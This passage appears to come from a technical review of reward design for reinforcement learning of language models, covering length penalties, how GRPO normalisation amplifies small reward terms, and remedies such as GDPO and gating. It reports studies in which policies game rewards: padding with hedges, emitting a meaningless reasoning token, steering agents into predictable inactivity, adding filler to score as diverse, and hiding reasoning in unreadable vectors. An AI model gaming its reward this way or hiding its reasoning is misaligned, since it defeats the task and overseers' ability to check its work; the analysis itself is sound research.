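The gain in the full reward is weaker evidence than it looks. The full reward includes the two factors, and both lower it more for rewrites trained without them. That difference alone would account for a gain of about 1.3%, roughly the gain in the table. The higher relevance to clicked videos is better evidence, since the factors do not affect it.

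The penalty also still allows hedging. An added phrase increases the reward if it raises the relevance to clicked videos by more than about 2.6% and changes nothing else, even when the rewrite hits the limit. This may be one reason why 38% of the rewrites still reached it.

The developers noticed the problem only because they were tracking length and truncation separately from the reward. They now retrain the model every week and release a new version only if the reward measures improve and four other measures, including these two, stay within set bounds. Over five months they held back four of 20 versions, three of which passed the reward check but failed on the other measures.

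### Concise answers and guesses

RecGPT-Mobile-V2 predicts what a shopper will search for next from recent purchases, clicks and searches. It has to run on a phone, where long reasoning is slow and uses a lot of power. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* explains that penalising every token equally does not work here, because length alone cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones. A short response may be concise because the shopper's intention is obvious, or it may guess a popular search and ignore the shopper's history. A long response may repeat itself, or it may contain a necessary inference, such as which accessory fits a camera bought last week.

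An experiment that supplied reasoning in the prompt supports this distinction. The developers gave the model a full explanation of the shopper's behaviour, with the correct search masked, and scored how closely its prediction matched the real search on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation raised the score by only 0.02 when the behaviour pointed directly to the next search, but by about 0.085 when the model had to infer a need from a purchase or choose between several possible intentions. A penalty that removes all reasoning would therefore do little harm in the easy cases and much more in the others.

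The developers then trained the same starting model with a series of rewards. In the table, a hard failure is an unusable output, such as an empty search or one that names a product without support in the shopper's history.

| Training reward | Quality | Hard failures | Outputs with written reasoning | Median reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
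| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality minus a fixed charge for length | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Charge only above a fixed budget, and only for good predictions | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| Same, with a separate budget for each shopper's history | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| Full design | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

With the fixed penalty, quality reached 72.8% partway through training, with a median of six tokens of reasoning. If the developers had stopped there, they could have reported almost the full gain in quality at a tenth of the length. With further training, the model stopped writing its reasoning, and quality fell below its starting level.

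Applying the length penalty only to good predictions, and only to their tokens above a budget, repaired the damage. Because the quality requirement and the budget were introduced together, the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The full design also adjusts the penalty's strength during training, multiplies quality by the length factor, and drops the length factor for a group if it would rank a clearly worse prediction above a better one.

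The quality scores come partly from the same AI evaluator that supplied the training reward, so they may overstate the improvement. Hard failures depend on fixed checks instead, and they follow the same pattern.

### One price for easy and hard problems

The marginal rule also explains why a single penalty per token rarely suits every problem. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 tokens on an easy problem, although its accuracy stops improving after 300. On a hard problem it writes 10,000 tokens, and each one adds 0.00004 to its accuracy, for a total of 40%. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the policy maximises its reward by giving up on the hard problem. With a penalty of 0.00002, it keeps the long reasoning, but cutting the 700 useless tokens from the easy solution raises its reward by only 0.014.

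*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang et al., 2026) makes a similar argument and scales the length penalty by the share of rollouts in the group that are correct. If two of eight are correct, the penalty has a quarter of its full strength. The paper also compares the length of a correct answer only with that of other correct answers.

They tested the scaling on a 1.5B model that scored 21.9% on the hard problems of AIME 2025 before training. With the scaled penalty, it reached 26.5% and used 9,616 tokens per problem. With the same penalty at a constant strength, it stayed at 21.9% and used 8,992 tokens. The two versions were almost equally accurate on the easier MATH500. The result fits the argument, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point difference is fewer than two problems.

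Part of Peng and colleagues' explanation is that a constant penalty rate tends to be too lenient on easy problems, but other results in their paper contradict this. When they trained two models with a plain linear penalty, accuracy fell most on GSM8K, their easiest test. One model's accuracy there fell from 81.2% to 76.1% as its solutions shrank from 1,683 to 421 tokens. The other's fell from 86.9% to 77.2% as its solutions shrank from 1,700 to 224 tokens. On AIME 2025, the first model gained 1.4 points and the second lost 3.6.

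The choice of training problems may explain this. All of them came from competitions, so the reward never measured accuracy on GSM8K. On the easiest training problems, nearly every rollout would be right, so GRPO would mainly reward differences in length. (The section "How group normalisation makes small terms large" explains why tiny differences can have a large effect.) A policy could learn to be extremely brief whenever a problem looked easy, without losing accuracy on the training problems it could solve that way. It would then also be too brief on problems that looked easy but needed a longer answer.

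*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared several penalties on a 1.5B model and found errors in both directions. Two of the penalties take reward away from correct answers that are longer than a fixed limit. Another, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025, measures how many standard deviations a correct answer's length is above or below the group's average.

| Length penalty | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
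|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Limit of about 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Limit of about 8,000 tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Distance from average, divided by standard deviation | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Multiplicative rescaling | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The fixed limits harmed only the hard problems, because the easy ones rarely need so many tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation harmed the easy ones instead. Rollouts on an easy problem tend to have similar lengths. If their standard deviation is 10 tokens, a response 20 tokens longer than average gets the same penalty as one 6,000 tokens longer than average on a hard problem where the standard deviation is 3,000. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to cut a few more tokens from solutions that are already short. In one example, it cut its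 working on a simple rotation problem to a single incorrect line.

Multiplicative rescaling divides by the average length, which stays well above zero even when the rollouts are alike. However, Peng and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the right answers' lengths, and their models did at least as well on GSM8K after training as before, so dividing by the standard deviation does not always cause this failure. The strength of the penalty and the amount of training probably matter too.

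RecGPT-Mobile-V2 uses a separate response-length budget for each shopper's history instead of a general measure of difficulty. The training program sets the budget near the short end of the range of lengths among rollouts with good predictions. Only tokens above the budget reduce the reward, so making a response shorter than the budget earns nothing extra. If fewer than two rollouts are good enough, the program applies no length penalty. In the earlier table, this change reduced the median reasoning length from 42 to 24 tokens, and quality rose slightly.

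A length budget based on the policy's own responses can keep falling. Once most rollouts are near the budget, the shorter ones are shorter than before, which lowers the next budget. RecGPT-Mobile-V2 limits this with a fixed minimum and the quality requirement. Its protection therefore depends on how well its quality measure detects when a shorter explanation omits something the prediction needed.

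### What remains in the written reasoning

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that moderate pressure to shorten responses can remove mostly repetition, while strong pressure can also remove steps that carry information. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* found, in the experiment with supplied explanations, that a short account of the relevant evidence helped slightly more than a full five-part explanation. Most of the useful information was in a small part of the text, so a policy could in principle write much less and still show the basis for its prediction.

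Under the fixed penalty, by contrast, the model's reasoning consisted for a time of a single token. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11 percentage points, but replacing it with a token from another response made almost no difference. The model needed a token in that position before it could give its answer, but the token's content did not matter.

A policy can also shorten its text by moving its reasoning into a form people cannot read. In one version of their method, Xie and colleagues let a model replace pieces of written reasoning with internal vectors. These vectors filled 17% of the reasoning positions when the reward covered only accuracy, and 67% when it also penalised the written share. Accuracy was almost the same, at 77.3% and 77.1%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed how much of the reasoning had become unreadable.

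## How group normalisation makes small terms large

Under GRPO, lowering the weight of a length penalty may not weaken it in the groups where it has the most influence. If every rollout in a group fails the task, only the auxiliary terms of the reward differ. These terms then determine the group's standard deviation, and dividing by it cancels their weight.

Suppose every rollout in a group gets the same task reward *C*, plus an auxiliary term *s* with weight λ. Rollout *i* scores *C* + λ*sᵢ*. If the term has mean *m* and standard deviation σ within the group, the rewards have mean *C* + λ*m* and standard deviation λσ, so the advantage is

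*Aᵢ* = λ(*sᵢ* − *m*) / (λσ) = (*sᵢ* − *m*) / σ

A model writes four answers to a question, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Each answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 0.01 points for every thousand tokens. If all four are wrong, their rewards run from −0.01 to −0.04, with a mean of −0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.0112. The shortest answer's reward is 0.015 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.015/0.0112, or +1.34. Cutting the penalty to 0.001 makes both that difference and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantage stays the same. The table compares this group with one in which the two longest answers are right.

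| Answer | All wrong, penalty 0.01 | All wrong, penalty 0.001 | Two longest right, penalty 0.01 | Two longest right, penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | +1.34 | +1.34 | −0.990 | −0.999 |
| 2,000 tokens | +0.45 | +0.45 | −1.010 | −1.001 |
| 3,000 tokens | −0.45 | −0.45 | +1.010 | +1.001 |
| 4,000 tokens | −1.34 | −1.34 | +0.990 | +0.999 |

In the mixed group, correctness determines almost all of the advantage, and the weight works as the designer would expect. With a penalty of 0.01, the advantages of the two shortest answers, which are a thousand tokens apart in length, differ by 0.02. In the all-wrong group, the same gap in length makes a difference of 0.89, about 44 times as much. With a penalty of 0.001, the ratio is about 450.

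A plain right-or-wrong reward does not have this problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the size of its update depends on the group's standard deviation. The update is largest when half the answers in the group are right and zero when all or none are. Adding an auxiliary term makes the all-right and all-wrong groups produce updates too.

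Most software adds a tiny constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026) show in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* that this replaces σ in the formula above with σ + ε/λ. With their ε of one millionth, the advantages in the example would halve only if the penalty fell to about a millionth of a point per thousand tokens.

Their own reward shows why preventing wrong answers from outscoring right ones is not enough. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems without reference answers, treating the majority answer among eight rollouts as correct. A rollout that agrees with the majority earns 1 point and any other loses 1. For those that agree, an extra term adds or subtracts at most 0.05, depending on how the model's uncertainty changes over the response. A majority answer therefore always scores at least 0.95 and any other exactly −1.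 But when all eight agree, the extra term alone sets the advantages, even if their answer is wrong.

Any variation would produce updates in such a group, so Gwak and Ritter included a control run with random scores. They also suggest a closer control that would shuffle the real extra terms among the majority answers, which would keep the same set of advantages but break their connection to the reasoning.

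### When every answer is right

The weight also cancels when every rollout succeeds, so rewarding brevity only in correct answers does not prevent the problem. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive this in *APR* for a narrower length penalty. They found that reasoning models often keep checking an answer after first reaching it, and rarely change it. In one 1.5B model, this checking took up about 40% of the reasoning in correct responses. Their reward deducts a small amount for each token of checking, but only if the final answer is correct. When every answer in a group is correct, normalisation cancels the per-token amount.

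They therefore trained with DAPO, which updates the policy only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This limits how much the division can enlarge an auxiliary term. In a mixed group of 16 with scores of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies small differences by two to about four. But the policy no longer learns to be brief on problems it always solves, where shorter answers may be safest.

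Even without this filter, the weight can matter over a whole run, because many groups are mixed. Chang and colleagues found that, over 250 steps of GRPO, a penalty of 0.0002 per token improved accuracy by 4.0% more than one of 0.0005, but shortened responses by 4.4% less. DAPO took 50 steps to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in 250. Chang and colleagues attribute this speedup to DAPO's soft length limit, so the comparison does not show how much the filter helped.

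Training can penalise a right answer even when almost every answer in its group is right. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* gives the case of a group with 15 right answers out of 16. Suppose the paper's multiplicative length penalty has a strength of 0.33, one right answer is 50% longer than the group's average, and all the other responses are equally long. The long answer scores 0.67, below the group's mean of about 0.71, so training makes it less likely. The paper keeps the penalty mild and also drops groups in which every answer gets full marks.

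### A reward for predicting what comes next

Wang (2026) found in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* that an amplified auxiliary term can destroy a policy. The study covers 74 preregistered training runs, a few of them unfinished at publication. Most of the runs used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. In the main environment, ALFWorld, a model carries out household tasks by text in at most 50 steps each. It earns 10 points for success and none for failure.

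Success was rare early in training, so Wang added a reward for each step. The model predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible, and a program checked the prediction. If Φ<sub>*t*</sub> is the accuracy of the prediction at step *t*, from 0 to 1, the extra reward is λ(Φ<sub>*t*</sub> − Φ<sub>*t*−1</sub>), with λ usually 0.1. Over an episode the intermediate values cancel, so the total is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The extra reward resembles potential-based shaping, but without the usual guarantee, because the potential depends on the policy's predictions.

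In ALFWorld and a simulated online shop, success fell to almost zero in every run that kept this reward with ordinary group normalisation. In ALFWorld, the 4B model's success rate fell from 34.4% at step 25 to 0% at step 85, while its predictions became perfectly accurate because it had learned to make its surroundings predictable. A collapsed 1.7B policy visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made fewer invalid actions, so it would have scored better on a check for valid behaviour.

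Reducing the weight did not help:

| Weight λ | Advantages in failed groups | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | up to about ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | up to about ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | up to about ±7.2 | 1.0% |

Advantages this large cannot occur in a group of four ordinary rollouts, where the maximum is 1.73. Wang's software scored each step separately and pooled the steps of all four rollouts, up to 200 steps. Suppose 196 steps earn nothing, two earn 0.1 and two lose 0.1. The standard deviation is then 0.014, and the four nonzero steps get advantages of +7.1 or −7.1. The advantages would be the same if those steps earned or lost only 0.01.

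The effect also reinforced itself. A policy that steers toward predictable surroundings completes fewer tasks, so more of its groups contain only failures, and the prediction reward determines more of the updates. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of such groups rose from roughly half to 100%.

Wang then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The results below are for the 4B model, first from small checks near the end of training and then from a separate test of 140 games.

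| Set-up | End of training | 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing only the division restored success to at least the baseline level. The prediction reward still did not help, since the policy did as well without it. Wang describes dropping all-fail groups as a partial rescue because it finished training about ten points below the baseline. In the 140-game test, however, the gap was about two points, well within what chance could produce.

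Comparisons with other training methods also suggest that dividing by the standard deviation within each group causes the collapse. GiGPO divides this way and collapsed. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ do not, and none of them collapsed. REINFORCE++ does divide by a standard deviation, but it uses that of the whole batch. A batch usually contains some successes, so its standard deviation remains large even when every attempt at one task fails.

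Amplification alone did not cause a complete collapse. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers of similar spread, success fell to 23.4%. The policy could not increase this random reward by changing its behaviour, so the reward did not favour any one behaviour.

Once the policy had collapsed, none of the fixes Wang tried restored it. In one run, Wang slowly reduced the weight to zero, but the policy did not recover even in the last 30 steps, when the weight was almost zero. In another, Wang removed the division 70 steps after success had first reached zero, and success stayed at zero for the next 50 steps. Every attempt at the task was failing and nearly every prediction was right, so almost nothing distinguished a good rollout from a bad one. Reducing the weight to zero early in training, before the decline began, prevented the collapse, and that run ended at 40.1%.

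Most of these set-ups had only one run, all the comparisons used one family of models, and the training budget was a quarter of the usual size. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but the gap between 1% and 52% is too large to dismiss as noise. The main result also held in the online shop, where success was 60.4% for the baseline, 1.0% with the prediction reward and 59.4% with the prediction reward but without the division. The shop gave partial credit for imperfect purchases, so the drop could occur even when task rewards differed within a group, as long as the prediction reward varied more.

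### Length terms on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* to explain why length penalties sometimes ruin a model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A right answer earned 1 point plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. A second length term, with weight β, applied only to wrong answers. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and averaged 5,553 tokens per response.

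| Weight β on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.0%, 2,977 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens | 67.8%, 970 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 tokens | 65.4%, 1,005 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 tokens | 62.8%, 832 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 tokens | 82.8%, 1,812 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

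Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers is the main cause of collapse, and that brevity bonuses on right answers cause it only occasionally. The table gives limited support for this. Until step 800, the second run with no length term on wrong answers looks almost the same as the run with a weight of 0.01. There is only one run for each positive weight, and one of the two runs without the term also collapsed, so chance could explain the difference.

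They also report that all eight methods with such a term collapsed, compared with one of six without it. The eight must include GRPO-LEAD, which collapsed to 55.8%, but the formula given for it scores every wrong answer −1, whatever its length. By that formula, GRPO-LEAD belongs with the methods that reward brevity only in right answers.

The proposed mechanism has a more basic problem. For a wrong answer of ℓ tokens, the printed length term is

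−β(1 − ℓ/*L*)

where *L* is the limit of 8,192 tokens. With β at 0.01, a wrong answer of 1,024 tokens scores −0.00875 and one of 4,096 tokens scores −0.005. The formula therefore rewards wrong answers for being longer, yet the analysis replaces it with −βℓ, which penalises length, and argues that this steadily shortens the reasoning. The general definition and the later list of exact formulas both have the same sign, so this does not look like a single misprint.

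If the experiments used the printed formula, the term on wrong answers encouraged longer responses, so it cannot explain why they became shorter. Adly and colleagues deliberately rewarded longer wrong answers in their medical model, and its responses gradually lengthened. If the code used the opposite sign, the explanation may still be right, but readers cannot tell from the formulas which reward produced the results. One comparison method does penalise long wrong answers, because it subtracts 0.3ℓ/*L* from every reward. It ended with 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

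In a group of two wrong answers with different rewards, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, and each reward is that same distance from the mean. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, however small the difference. Lee and colleagues also say that advantages grow without limit as the answers in an all-wrong group approach the same length, but their own calculation for two wrong answers contradicts this. They mistakenly let the standard deviation shrink to zero while treating the difference between the lengths as fixed.

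For a group of 16 rollouts, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.9. Normalisation can give a trivial difference as much influence as a large one, but only up to this limit. The advantages shrink if the differences become small compared with ε, and the group has no effect if there are no differences.

All-wrong groups were also probably too rare to explain what happened. If the policy solves a problem 70% of the time, the chance that 16 independent attempts all fail is about four in a billion. At 20% accuracy, it is only 2.8%. All-correct groups are much more common for a strong model, making up 18.5% of groups at 90% accuracy and 44% at 95%. In those groups, the brevity bonus alone determines the advantages, and its weight of 0.3 cancels in the normalisation.

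This could explain why a run collapsed even though wrong answers had no length term. Lee and colleagues also suspect that right answers became too short in that run, but they apply their argument about unlimited advantages to the right answers as a subgroup, which GRPO does not normalise separately. The brevity bonus has its full influence only when every answer in the group is right, and its effect weakens as the number of wrong answers grows.

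### An adaptive brevity bonus

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, removes the length term for wrong answers and adjusts the bonus for right ones during training. A right answer earns

1 + α × log(1 + 5(1 − ℓ/*B*)) / log 6

where α is the current weight and *B* is a length budget. The training program sets *B* to 85% of the recent average length of right answers, but never below 512 tokens. The weight starts at 0.02. After a warm-up of 200 steps, the program raises it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds steady, and lowers it by 5% if average accuracy has fallen by more than two percentage points over 100 steps.

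After 1,200 steps, ACOER had 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens per response, a 62% reduction. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These results are better than those of either fixed-bonus run, but they come from one run. One of the two fixed-bonus runs also avoided severe collapse, so a single success is weak evidence that ACOER reliably prevents it.

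If accuracy falls, the program lowers the adjustable weight α, which weakens the pressure for brevity in groups with both right and wrong answers. In groups where every answer is right, normalisation cancels α, so lowering it changes almost nothing. The budget *B* does not solve this either, because it shrinks as the policy's answers get shorter, and each token saved can then raise the bonus by more than before. The 512-token floor only limits this effect.

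Another fault in the bonus as printed is that it requires the logarithm of a negative number whenever a right answer exceeds the budget by more than 20%. Since the budget is normally 85% of the average length, this happens to any right answer more than 2% longer than average. The code presumably caps the length or the bonus, and the value of the cap would affect how strongly ACOER penalises long answers.

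### Dividing by response length

GRPO can change response length even when the reward has no length term. Its original form averages the loss (the quantity that training minimises) over the tokens in each response, then over the responses. Each token is therefore weighted by the response's advantage divided by the response's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.002 in a 500-token answer but only a tenth of that penalty, −0.0002, in a 5,000-token answer.

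For right answers, the same division favours short responses, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive update. Overall, it tends to lengthen responses when most of the policy's answers are wrong and shorten them when most are right.

Liu, Chen and colleagues identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025). Many researchers had taken DeepSeek-R1-Zero's increasingly long responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. Liu and colleagues argued that the division might account for part of the increase. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

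Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, divides every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length, and leaves out the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths with a right-or-wrong reward. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, so the experiment does not measure their effects separately.

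*RL in Name Only?* (2025) similarly found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer responses than training on right answers alone, as the length bias predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of right and wrong training examples without the length bias and found the same performance trends. The bias may therefore affect response length more than accuracy.

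DAPO introduced another remedy, token-level averaging, which adds up the loss over all tokens in all responses and divides by the total number of tokens. In the example of the two wrong answers, every token gets −1/5,500, so the long answer no longer receives a smaller penalty per token. Adly and colleagues used this method for their medical model. They note that their software counts tokens only within each local batch, the part of the data that one processor handles at a time, so a token's weight still depends slightly on which responses it is grouped with. Dividing by a constant instead of the token count removes this dependence.

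Under either remedy, dividing by the standard deviation still cancels a length penalty's weight. In the group of four wrong answers, the shortest would still get an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34. The original averaging encourages the shortest answer more strongly per token (+0.0013) than it discourages the longest (−0.0003). Token-level averaging makes the two equal in size, but the policy still has the same incentive to be brief when it cannot solve the problem.

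### What developers use in 2026

Developers have not settled on one version. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) still calls dividing by both response length and the group's standard deviation the standard method, and Gwak and Ritter also divide by the standard deviation. Others drop uniform groups, average over tokens or use Dr. GRPO. Wang notes that dividing by the standard deviation can help training converge when reward differences reflect real differences in success, which is one reason to keep it for a simple accuracy reward.

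The effect of the length bias also depends on the rest of the method. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO because the updates from good and bad responses roughly balance. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole responses instead of individual tokens. GSPO excludes many more tokens from the update, which can upset that balance.

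*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* tested several normalisations by training a model with about one billion parameters on primary-school maths problems. After 80 steps, the standard method had an accuracy of 52.6%, and two runs of Dr. GRPO had 52.9% and 54.4%. The paper concludes that the choice of normalisation hardly matters at this scale and after so little training. But dividing by the standard deviation mattered a great deal for Wang's agents, which had a dense auxiliary reward and frequent all-fail groups.

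## Weights, gates and separate normalisation of each term

Lowering the weight of a minor term does not reliably protect the important one, because GRPO cancels the weight in any group where only the minor term varies. Designers can instead normalise each term separately before adding them, or count one term only when the response has succeeded on another. They can also stop dividing by the standard deviation, or set a target for a term and let the training program adjust its weight.

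### Normalising before adding

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed the first of these, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). They start from a weakness of GRPO that appears with just two rollouts and two terms, each worth 0 or 1. The table gives the advantage of the higher-scoring rollout, and the other rollout's advantage is the negative of that number.

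| Group totals | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

GRPO produces the same update for all three groups. A rollout that earns both reward terms when the other rollout earns neither gets the same credit as one that is ahead by only one term.

GDPO normalises each term within the group, then multiplies by the weights and adds. For rollout *i* it computes

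*Sᵢ* = *w*₁ × (*r*₁*ᵢ* − mean of *r*₁) / (standard deviation of *r*₁) + *w*₂ × (*r*₂*ᵢ* − mean of *r*₂) / (standard deviation of *r*₂) + …

The program then normalises *S* over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding terms does not make the updates larger. Without this last step, some runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantage values each method can produce, and treat a higher count as a more precise training signal. This is weak support for GDPO, since adding random noise to the reward would also raise the count, so the case for the method has to rest on its experiments. One of their examples is also wrong. In it, two of three rollouts earn only the first term and the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero, and they claim that GDPO's are not. But each term equals 1 minus the other, so with equal weights the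 two normalised values cancel and GDPO's advantages are zero as well.

### Tool calls and the missing format

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four rollouts per question. A format term was worth 0 or 1. A correctness term, which compared the model's calls with reference calls, ran from −3 to 3. These are the results for the 1.5B model on a standard tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs:

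| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

For the 3B model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

The 0% probably comes from the different scales of the two terms. Suppose one rollout in four has the right format and the rollouts are otherwise equal. Without division by the standard deviation, that rollout's advantage is 0.75. If instead one rollout in four scores 3 for perfect tool calls and the others score −3, its advantage is 4.5, six times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both advantages 1.73. GRPO therefore learned the format because of the same amplification that ruined Wang's agents. In Wang's case, it amplified a term the designers cared much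 less about. A fairer test would have rescaled correctness to run from 0 to 1 before dropping the division, but the paper does not report one.

### Weights against gates

In the mathematics experiments, the reward had two competing terms, giving a response 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both GRPO and GDPO reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered further under GDPO than under GRPO, where the 1.5B model's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

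To prioritise correctness over length, Liu and colleagues first lowered the length weight for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B. They then added a gate that gave a response the length point only if its answer was also correct. Each cell below gives accuracy on AIME 2024, then the share of responses over 4,000 tokens. The original model scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its responses over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
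|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Halving the weight on the length term barely changed how many responses exceeded the length limit. Adding the gate at full weight had a much larger effect. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points and the share of over-length responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

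An example shows why the gate has more effect. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 40% of the time within the limit and 55% of the time if it runs over. With length weight *w*, a short attempt earns 0.4 + *w* on average and a long one earns 0.55, so the policy earns more by stopping early when *w* is above 0.15. With the gate, a short attempt earns 0.4 × (1 + *w*) on average, and the break-even weight rises to 0.375. The gate in effect multiplies the length weight by the chance of a correct answer, so it reduces the incentive to stop early most on the hardest problems.

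AIME is a small test, so the average over five benchmarks is steadier. The gate raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%. GRPO's stayed at 68.3% when the gate was added at full weight, but reached 70.6% with the gate and a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues also write that weights behave more predictably once the gate is in place. This holds for GRPO, but under GDPO nearly all the change in over-length responses on AIME came from the first reduction in weight, from 1 to 0.75, and accuracy hardly changed.

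*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives stronger evidence that weights have more effect when each term is normalised separately. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues trained a 3B vision-language model to plan a car's path. The reward had terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and keeping to the right direction, plus a term for progress and comfort. Moving from equal weights to a set with 0.8 on the drivable area raised compliance with that term from 62.5% to 64.3% when they added the terms before normalising, and from 66.1% to 76.5% when they normalised each term first. Compliance was 78.9% before reinforcement learning, so training lowered it in all four cases, even with separate normalisation and the higher weight.

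A gate does not make the auxiliary term harder to exploit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplied correctness on maths problems by a score for word sequences that no other rollout in the group contained, so a wrong answer earned nothing, as under a gate. The policy learned to add text in another language or remarks about how difficult the problem was, and its average accuracy was 22.5%, against 23.4% without the diversity term. Replacing that score with a classifier that judged whether two solutions really differed raised accuracy to 26.9%.

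### When every answer is wrong

Liu and colleagues do not analyse groups in which every rollout fails, but the advantages can be calculated from their formula. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, two within the length limit and two over it, and the length weight is 0.25. GRPO gives the short answers +1 and the long ones −1, whatever the weight. Under GDPO, the correctness term is constant and contributes nothing. The length term contributes its weight times its normalised value, so the advantages are +0.25 and −0.25 before the batch step. GDPO therefore still trains the policy to prefer short wrong answers to long ones, but the weight limits how strongly it does so.

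That limit depends on the rest of the batch. If correctness varies in half of the groups and is unrelated to length, the standard deviation over the batch is about 0.75, and the short wrong answers get an advantage of +0.33. If 99% of the groups contain only failures, the advantage is +0.93. If every group contains only failures, the batch normalisation cancels the weight and the advantage is +1 again. Separate normalisation would therefore have given Wang's agents the least protection after they had stopped succeeding altogether.

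With a gate, the length term is zero for every wrong answer, so a group with only wrong answers has no effect on length under either method. Filtering out groups with uniform rewards does not always achieve the same result. Liu and colleagues used such a filter in their maths runs, but its setting refers to the reward of the whole response. If that means the total reward, a group of four wrong answers would pass the filter when some are over the length limit and others are within it, because their totals would differ.

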